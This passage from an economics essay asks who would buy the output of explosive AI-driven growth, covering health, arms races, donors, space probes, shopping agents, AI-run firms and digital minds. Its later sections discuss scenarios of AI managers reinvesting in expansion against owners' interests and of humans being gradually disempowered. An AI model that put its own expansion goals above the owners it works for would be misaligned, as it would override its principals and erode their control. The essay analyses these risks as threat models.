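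Health spending can keep rising with income even at an elasticity of 0.7. If income grew by 30% a year, health spending would grow by 20%. But after a hundredfold rise in income, health's share of American GDP would have fallen from 18% to under 5%, so over 95% of output would need other uses. With an elasticity of 1.1, health's share would rise to 29%.

People can also want more health without spending more on it. If AI systems discovered a $10 pill that cured cancer, people would be healthier and hospitals would sell less. Health could absorb explosive growth only if each further gain stayed expensive, as it might if research kept getting harder. Trammell argues in his Forethought essay that when ideas get harder to find and larger quantities of goods can't substitute for them, an efficient economy devotes a rising share of output to research. American spending on research and development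 has risen from under 1% of GDP before 1950 to 3.5% now.

Trammell points out that people who discount the future satiate in years of life. At a discount rate of 2%, an 80-year life is worth about 80% as much as an endless one, and a 200-year life 98%. Such people would pay little today for research that might help them in 150 years. As that date approached, though, they would value their next ten years as much as they value the next ten now.

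Governments and insurers pay most American medical bills, so voters and employers would have to accept the cost of more care. GDP counts medical care and research but not the extra years of life they provide. American health spending rose by 4.5% in 2025 after inflation, which is slow for something people supposedly want without limit.

### Arms races, lawsuits and other contests

The value of a contest good depends on how much of it a buyer has relative to rivals. Trammell's examples in the Forethought essay include weapons, cybersecurity, legal services, marketing, religious and political campaigning, and beauty products.

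If two countries have 100 drones each and one of them adds 10%, its share of the total rises from 50% to 52.4%. The effect would be the same if each started with 1,000. One more drone is worth a tenth as much in the second case, but there are ten times as many drones, so total spending on them stays the same relative to goods whose value hasn't changed. Trammell treats this as the natural central case, in which a contest good's share of spending stays constant as its quantity grows.

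Other contests work differently. In a lawsuit, the evidence may decide the case once both sides have spent enough, so hiring more lawyers would make no difference and their share of spending would fall. In a war, luck can affect the outcome when forces are small, but when they are very large, the side that spends more might be almost certain to win. Falling even slightly behind would then be disastrous, so the military share could rise indefinitely.

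Satiation in ordinary goods also raises the military share of output. Suppose each of the two countries values a given share of military power equally at every income and initially spends 2.5% of its output on arms. If η for ordinary consumption is 1, arms stay at 2.5% of output. If η is 2, arms spending rises with the square of consumption, and would reach 20% of output after nine or ten years of 30% growth and half of output after about 17. By then both countries would have 1,600 times as many weapons as at the start, but their relative strength would be unchanged.

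Davidson argued to Vollrath that if AI made weapons much cheaper, countries seeking influence over each other might spend more on them. Vollrath agreed that demand would then favour fast growth.

Military spending has followed income loosely and has responded much more to danger. It fell from about 3.6% of world GDP in 1970–1990 to 1.9% in 2010–2018, although incomes rose, because the Cold War ended. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, puts it at $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world GDP. China's military spending rose by 62% between 2016 and 2025 while its share of Chinese GDP stayed at 1.7%, as Trammell's central case predicts for a growing economy. For medium-sized powers, *A dynamic panel analysis using SIPRI's extended military expenditure data* finds an income elasticity above 1, so the share of GDP they spend on their militaries tends to rise as they get richer.

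In *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) estimated countries' military spending from their probability of entering a deadly conflict, their arms races and the military spending of friendly countries. A threat can raise spending greatly, as in Ukraine, where the military's share of GDP rose from 3.7% in 2016 to 40% in 2025.

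Even military spending at Ukraine's share of output would not absorb explosive growth for long. If civilian spending stood still, raising the world's military share from 2.5% to 40% would absorb less than two years of 30% growth. After nearly nine years, the military would need 90% of output. Rival countries could also agree to stop the buildup, since both sides would be better off with fewer weapons, and a country that expected to be ten times richer in nine years would have a lot to lose from a war. But rapid growth could make agreements harder to keep if a short lead in AI gave one side a lasting advantage.

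Taxpayers would pay for the weapons, and GDP would count them in full as government spending, even if they made nobody safer. Rivalry between firms adds much less to GDP, because their lawyers and advertising, like the computing they use up, count only through the value of what the firms sell. If two soft-drink companies each spent ten times as much on marketing but sold the same number of bottles, real GDP would not rise.

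### Donors who never have enough

Charity for people who already exist can absorb only a limited amount of output. A donor who wants to end poverty has nothing left to fund once nobody is poor, and a donor who pays for other people's pleasures can do so only until those people are satiated too.

Some donors want more good lives to exist. Total utilitarians want to maximise total wellbeing in the universe, whether by creating new beings or by helping existing ones. The millionth happy life counts as much to them as the first. Trammell also mentions people who want as many thriving ecosystems or beautiful works of art as possible.

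To show what this does to spending, he adds a donor to his formula for machine-made and human-made goods. Suppose people know how to turn a unit of capital into a happy artificial mind, and the donor values each one at α units of her own wellbeing. If she gives away a fraction p of her machine-made goods, K, her wellbeing is

αpK + 10(1 − e^(−(1−p)K)) + (1 − e^−L)

where L is again human-made goods. She keeps buying machine-made goods for herself until one more is worth only α, and gives away everything beyond that. If α is 0.1, she stops at 4.6 units, however rich she is. With 5 units she gives away 8%, with 100 units 95%, and with 1,000 units 99.5%.

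One such person could in principle come to dominate a fully automated economy, because she satiates more slowly than others, saves more and gradually buys capital from them. Suppose capital returns 35% a year, as in the earlier savings example, and everyone else has an η of 10, so their wealth grows by 3.3% a year. If the donor starts with a thousandth of the world's capital and reinvests all her returns, she owns half of it after 26 years. After about 32 years, the whole economy grows by more than 30% a year. If the others satiated more slowly, with an η of 2, she would need 47 years to own half.

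In this example, a dollar invested for a year would let her create 35% more lives, so she would have a reason to postpone giving for as long as capital grew that fast. For decades she would mainly buy machines, which GDP would count as investment. GDP wouldn't count her gifts, because it leaves out transfers of money, but it would count the computers, energy and buildings that her foundation bought.

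The calculation holds only if the donor is extremely patient and governments let her keep a fortune larger than everyone else's. Engineers must also be able to make happy artificial minds, and the donor must be confident that they really are happy. Extra human lives wouldn't be enough, since human populations have rarely grown by more than about 4% a year.

### Sending probes to other galaxies

Space has room for more output than anyone could use on Earth. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation able to use the resources of its star could fairly easily launch a settlement of the whole reachable universe. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Fixed launchers then fire probes that can build copies of themselves on arrival. The launches would need about six hours of the Sun's energy.

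*What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours?*, a set of notes on that paper, reports that 116 million galaxies are within reach at half the speed of light and 4.13 billion at 99% of it.

Launching the probes would take six hours of the Sun's total output, which equals about 14 billion years of current world energy use. At 30% growth a year, the world would use that much in a single year after about 89 years. But for a civilisation that already had the collectors, the launches would take less than 0.1% of a year's energy, so they would add little demand. The large purchase would be the collectors, and somebody would have to want their energy for the rest of the year. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) says that earlier work shows sending the probes is feasible but neglects what they do once they arrive.

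A space programme that would look huge today would also be small beside explosive growth. World GDP is about $115 trillion, based on SIPRI's figures, so a year of 30% growth would add roughly $35 trillion. A programme costing $1 trillion a year, more than the United States spends on its armed forces, would absorb less than 3% of that increase. If world output grew by 30% a year and spending on everything except space grew by only 3%, space would have to absorb about $31 trillion in the first year and 69% of world output after five years.

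Hardly anyone would pay for space settlement as an investment. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 8.4 years to arrive, and its first message would take another 4.2 years to reach Earth. Money earning 30% a year at home would grow 27-fold in those 12.6 years. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, too far for any investor to wait for a return.

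Projects close to Earth can pay off sooner, but they mostly serve customers on the ground. Google, for example, announced in November 2025 that it planned to test AI chips on two satellites by early 2027. Sunlight in orbit might make computing cheaper, but the demand for that computing would still have to come from Earth.

Settling space would add demand of its own only if people wanted it for its own sake. Some might want humanity to survive a disaster on Earth, or want to explore. Total utilitarians would want the matter and energy in space to support more lives, so their demand for space is part of their demand for philanthropy. Others want to be ahead of their rivals. If rocket companies are partly status symbols, as Trammell thinks, two owners competing to have the larger fleet might never have enough ships. GDP would count the ships as investment and a government's exploration programme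 as public spending.

Growth from space settlement would eventually slow, even if people wanted to expand forever. Trammell notes that settlers can't travel faster than light, so resources from space can grow at most with the cube of time. The volume settlers could have reached grows by about 30% a year after ten years of travel, but by only 3% a year after a century.

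## Could AI agents or digital minds be the missing consumers?

The buyers considered so far have been people, or firms and governments that people run, but AI systems might become buyers too. An AI agent can shop with a person's money. An AI system that runs a firm can buy energy, chips and services to produce things. A digital mind, meaning an AI system or emulated brain with its own wants or experiences, could buy things for itself. Only a digital mind would be a consumer in the ordinary sense, but AI-run firms could also keep output growing if they kept buying from one another.

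### Agents that shop for people

AI agents already place orders and pay for them. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts these orders at online shops that use Forter's fraud checks. In the week of Black Friday 2026, agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season. Agents' average order was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly. Meta's Muse agent, introduced in September, placed 53% of agents' orders in the last full week of November.

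These orders still make up less than 1% of online shopping. According to Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, agents make 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of sales by value. Those shares don't fit Forter's order sizes, because 0.4% of orders at 2.2 times the usual price would be 0.9% of sales.

The software company Salesforce gave a much larger figure, forecasting that AI would influence 21% of the world's online sales that week, or $75.8 billion, as TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026) reports. That measure includes purchases in which AI only recommended something. For now, agents mostly browse, visiting product and search pages far more often than checkouts, according to the security firm's data in Southern's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (2026).

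One reason is that agents still choose badly. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't ask about requirements, such as whether a television had to work with a games console. Only 23% of American adults trust AI to handle transactions for them.

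AI shopping assistants matter to the demand objection only if people who use them buy more in total. Wahba reports that users of Walmart's AI assistant spent 35% more per order than the average customer. PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that people who used AI for most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average. But these shoppers also had bigger budgets, so the survey may only show that big spenders are more likely to use AI. Even if AI caused the whole 46%, and everyone spent that much more on everything, this would be a one-time rise, equal to about 17 months of explosive growth.

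An agent can also buy things its owner would not have bought. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), AI agents acted as customers who were free to buy nothing. They put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions, and their choices differed from those of human shoppers. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites work in which agents that bargained with other agents overspent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied the listings in a mock online shop and found that agents had buying biases, which differed from one AI model to another. Sellers will try to exploit such tendencies. But people can return goods or cap what an agent may spend, as OpenAI's new payment wallet lets them do, so mistaken purchases are unlikely to sustain decades of growth.

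Agents save time, but shopping takes Americans only about 0.7 hours a day. If they used all of that time for leisure and meals instead, and their spending per hour stayed the same, consumption would rise by 11%, or about five months of growth at 30% a year. Agents could help more by telling people about new goods they would enjoy, so that new products would take fewer years to spread. Demand would still depend on what people want, though, and someone who has all the furniture they can use will not need more because an agent can order it.

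### What counts as final consumption

Statisticians follow the United Nations' System of National Accounts, which defines final consumption as goods and services that households or the community use up to satisfy their needs or wants. Under this definition, firms have no final consumption. Goods and services that a firm uses up in production, such as electricity or computing, count as intermediate inputs, and its purchases of machines and buildings count as investment.

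The same rules apply to a firm run by AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, say that agents that can carry out long, complex tasks with little human oversight may spread across the economy in the coming decade. If one of them ran a chip maker, its electricity would be an input and its new factory would be investment, whatever the agent's reasons for buying them. Such firms could buy a huge amount without adding to consumption, and their investment would still add to GDP.

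Today people, governments and organisations such as companies and charities can legally own property, but AI systems cannot. An AI system can control a bank account that belongs to someone else, and it could in principle make every decision in a company whose shares belong to people. If lawmakers let AI systems earn and own money, GDP could jump without any physical change.

Suppose a firm sells $100 of goods to households, and its AI system uses $40 of electricity. For simplicity, suppose also that the power station buys nothing.

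| | The firm owns the AI system | The AI system earns $40 and buys its own electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Goods that households buy | $100 | $100 |
| Electricity counted as final consumption | $0 | $40 |
| GDP | $100 | $140 |

The same machines use the same electricity to make the same goods in both columns. GDP is 40% higher in the second only because statisticians would treat the AI system as a household. This change would raise GDP only once, but if the number of AI systems then doubled every year, their consumption would also double and count toward growth.

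### Companies that trade in order to grow

cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it a fallacy to ask who will buy the products once AI does all the jobs. Lions would happily eat any food you gave them, the post points out, but feeding them is pointless because they give little in return. Producers want customers who can pay with something useful, and an AI company can do that as well as a person can.

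Suppose one company makes chips and another makes electricity. Making a chip takes five units of electricity, and each chip can run machinery that generates ten units before the chip wears out. One chip then yields ten units of electricity, which make two chips, which yield twenty units. The two companies double in size each round by selling to each other, and neither has a human customer.

This is Tugan-Baranovsky's economy of machines that build machines, and Luxemburg objected that nobody would have a reason to run it. One possible reason, from cousin_it, is that growth itself can be the "ultimate good". An AI company sells goods to get resources, which it uses to own more territory. cousin_it expects competition to make companies behave this way whether or not a few humans remain in charge. One commenter thought robots would build yachts for billionaires, and another, Vladimir Nesov,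 replied that they might build them for other robots instead.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, reached a similar view by comparing AI to population growth. His post, *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, argues that many economists apply their intuitions about machines to advanced AI when they should apply their intuitions about workers. When a human population grows, demand for almost everything grows with it, and so does production. Economists explain this with Say's law, the idea that people who produce things earn the income to buy other things. Byrnes says the same explanation works for AIs.

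A commenter replied that people can consume for the sake of consuming, whereas an AI would have no purpose except making more money. Byrnes answered with two thought experiments.

- AI systems want films, cars and smartphones, as humans do. If human populations could grow from small beginnings by producing for one another, so could these AI systems, and much faster, because copying software takes less time than raising a child.
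- AI systems want to complete ambitious projects, such as curing cancer or building paperclip factories the size of a galaxy. Some people already spend their money in this way. Jeff Bezos puts about $2 billion a year into his rocket company, and the economy would not collapse if everyone bought rockets instead of films.

The commenter objected to the claim about rockets, arguing that whether spending is final or intermediate depends on the intention behind it. People could spend their own money on rockets without harm if they expected no financial return, but companies are supposed to make money for their owners. If every large company announced that it would spend all its funds on rockets without seeking profit, lenders' and shareholders' claims would lose much of their value and the economy would collapse. An AI system that spent a company's money on its own projects would have preferences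 unconnected with those of the owners, and the commenter wanted an argument for expecting that.

Byrnes responded that the difference between final and intermediate goods was "just accounting". Where slavery was legal, the food that slaves ate was presumably counted as an input to farming, like fuel for a tractor. Replacing slavery with an identical system under another name would have reclassified the food as final consumption and raised measured GDP. He argued that what matters is whether the number of AI systems explodes and what they do.

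### Does a wish to expand work like a want?

In growth models, a company whose only goal was to own more capital would reinvest nearly everything, as would owners who value wealth for its own sake. Like a patient donor, the company could start small and eventually own most of the world's capital.

The economist Anton Korinek built this equivalence into a model. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), humans and machines both absorb resources to maintain themselves, improve and multiply. We can describe either as maximising its wellbeing or the growth of its numbers without changing the mathematics, and we can call the resources they absorb "consumption" or "investment". Korinek concludes that an economy in which machines produce only for machines can function well, and that it is a fallacy to claim humans are needed to provide demand.

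His machines can still run out of something. In the simplest version, output is

Y = T^α × (work by humans + work by machines)^(1 − α)

where T is land, energy and anything else that nobody can make more of, and α is the share of income that goes to whoever owns it. As machines multiply, each has less land and energy to work with, and growth stops when an extra machine produces only enough for its own upkeep. After that, output can grow only if machines become more productive. In a machine-only economy with an α of 0.5, output growth of 30% a year requires their productivity to grow by 30% too. With an α of 0.2, productivity growth of 6.8% is enough. Scarce resources can therefore halt this economy, but satiation cannot.

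A goal such as expansion replaces a human want only if the goal has no natural end and whoever has it controls the money. A company that existed to cure cancer would stop buying once it had succeeded, but one that aimed to build as many factories as possible would never have enough. The commenter's objection to Byrnes has force on the second condition, because today's companies depend on investors who expect profits that they can eventually spend, and an AI manager that ignored them would lose its job.

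The objection gets weaker as owners get closer to satiation. An owner who has no use for further dividends loses nothing if the company reinvests them. In Saint-Paul's model, satiated people don't mind whether capital accumulates or depreciates. An AI manager that favoured expansion could therefore go ahead without opposition from owners, as long as the machines caused people no trouble. A company that financed its growth from its own earnings would also need no lenders. Korinek suggests that large technology companies already resemble such agents, since they absorb growing amounts of resources to improve themselves while their shareholders have very limited control.

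None of this shows that AI companies will have such goals. cousin_it relies on competition to select for them, because a company that reinvests everything outgrows one that pays dividends. But the law can interfere with that selection by letting governments tax retained profits, break up large companies and refuse to sell land, and by letting shareholders replace managers. In the post's world, where companies are "burning resources for growth by economic and military means", nobody enforces such rules any more.

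### Minds that earn and spend

Digital minds with wants of their own would be final consumers even under a strict definition. The economist Robin Hanson described an economy of them in *The Age of Em* (2016). His "ems" are emulations, computer models of particular human brains that think and feel as the original people would. Employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so competition between copies drives wages down to roughly the cost of running one more. Ems spend these wages on computer hardware, energy and some leisure in virtual worlds. Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so, while ordinary humans live on their investments.

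Satiation would not restrain demand in Hanson's economy, because ems are poor and their number keeps growing. Suppose a million ems each spend $1,000 a year, and their number doubles every month. After 20 months, their total spending would rise from $1 billion a year to about $1,000 trillion a year, roughly nine times today's world GDP, though each em would still spend only $1,000 a year. The limit on growth is how fast the hardware can be built.

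Hanson's forecast depends on emulating human brains, which may prove harder than building other kinds of AI. Other digital minds might differ much more from people. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom list reasons some could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Such minds could cost less to keep alive, think much faster, copy themselves within minutes, and feel pleasures without getting used to them.

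Running faster than a human brain would give a digital mind more time in which to consume. If it ran 1,000 times as fast and never slept, it would experience about 8.8 million hours in a calendar year. If it spent one cent in each of those hours, it would spend about $88,000 a year, more than the average American does at about $10.50 per waking hour.

Getting a lot of wellbeing from few resources does not by itself create demand, though. A mind content with $10 of electricity a year would spend less than a person. Total demand is the number of minds multiplied by what each one spends, so contented minds could absorb explosive growth only if their numbers grew explosively. That would happen if they wanted to reproduce and could pay for copies, or if someone else, such as a philanthropist, paid for them.

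Shulman and Bostrom think the gap in efficiency could leave room for both humans and digital minds. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The split achieves almost as much as giving digital minds everything, and it is better than giving everything to humans according to many moral views. After 35 years of 30% annual growth, world output would be about 10,000 times today's, so 0.01% of it would about equal all of today's output.

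### What consciousness and law would change

Nobody knows whether any AI system is or could be conscious, but the physical side of growth does not depend on the answer. Korinek (2018) points out in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that a machine can absorb resources without a soul or a conscious mind. Computer viruses already do so without anyone's permission. Whether machines multiply depends on how well they can build more machines, the energy and land available, and the goals of the people or systems that control them.

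Property law decides who receives the income. In Korinek's model, when humans own all the scarce resources, machines earn just enough for their upkeep, whether we describe them as human property or as free but without wealth. With an α of 0.2, the human owners of land and energy receive a fifth of output however many machines there are. If machines can own land, they can save and buy more of it. The law also determines whether machines' upkeep counts as an input or as final consumption, and therefore how large GDP is.

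Whether the growth benefits anyone depends partly on whether the buyers are conscious. If companies without experiences traded with one another and no human benefited, output could rise a thousandfold without making anyone better off. The same GDP figures could represent an enormous gain in wellbeing if the buyers were digital minds that enjoyed what they bought. The premise that people produce things for human beings to consume would be false in both cases, but the extra output would satisfy wants, in the sense relevant to the objection, only in the second.

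Beliefs about AI consciousness could affect growth indirectly. A society convinced that its AI systems had feelings might give them wages and property, which would make them consumers, while a society convinced that they had none might forbid this.

### When people are no longer the main customers

Firms with other customers may respond less to what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could permanently lose control over their future even if no AI system ever seized power. It looks at the economy, culture and the state. According to a summary in 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, these systems roughly serve people's interests now, partly because they need human workers and partly because firms learn what to make from what consumers buy. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of coffee shops, which are everywhere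 in British cities because so many workers want coffee and have wages to spend on it.

Suppose people account for 95% of spending, and AI-run firms buying for their own purposes account for the other 5%. If human spending grows by 3% a year and the firms' spending by 50%, the firms spend more than people after eight years, and after 15 years people account for 6% of the total. People would still be 56% richer than at the start if prices stayed the same. But inventors would mostly work on what the firms wanted, and the firms could outbid people for energy and land. Households already paid more for computers in 2026, when demand for AI hardware exceeded supply.

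cousin_it gives a harsher version, in which humans are like the small creatures in the video game Factorio that live around automated factories. If one of them offered a factory owner a bundle of twigs to leave the local water alone, the owner would refuse, because other companies would pay more for what the water could produce. Korinek derives a similar result. If machines' productivity keeps growing, human wages and numbers fall toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

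- AI systems have no property rights, so humans keep the income from everything scarce.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that human goods require.
- Human labour is essential for something that machines cannot do without.

The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues concerns ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will no longer earn wages, but argues that some will still own capital, that superhuman AI could invest it for them, and that all income will go to humans if AI systems earn no wages. This is Korinek's first condition. It protects people who own capital, but the paper expects them to be a small fraction of humanity.

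Ownership protects human influence less well if the owners are satiated. They would leave most of their income invested, so their companies' purchases would shape the economy more than their own shopping did. The owners would have given up this influence voluntarily, and they could still direct the companies if they took the trouble. But regaining influence might be difficult if AI managers had run everything for decades.

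*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism of such scenarios, that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The demand objection is one reason to doubt this assumption, because firms might stop paying for AI progress if it impoverished their customers. That reason no longer holds if AI-run firms are good enough customers for one another. If cousin_it's argument is right, it therefore makes the warning from Kulveit and colleagues more serious.

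Governments would also have to find new things to tax. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, describes two stages. In the first, people are still the main consumers, and taxes on consumption can replace taxes on wages. In the second, AI systems that act for themselves produce most of the economic value and absorb a growing share of resources. A tax on human consumption may then raise too little, because it would not cover what the AI systems buy.

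Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on such systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding when to cut a growing forest. The right tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. If the systems' resources grew by 35% a year, each dollar left untaxed would become about $20 after ten years, so patient people would gain by waiting. But they would gain only if the government could still collect the tax from systems that by then owned most of the economy.
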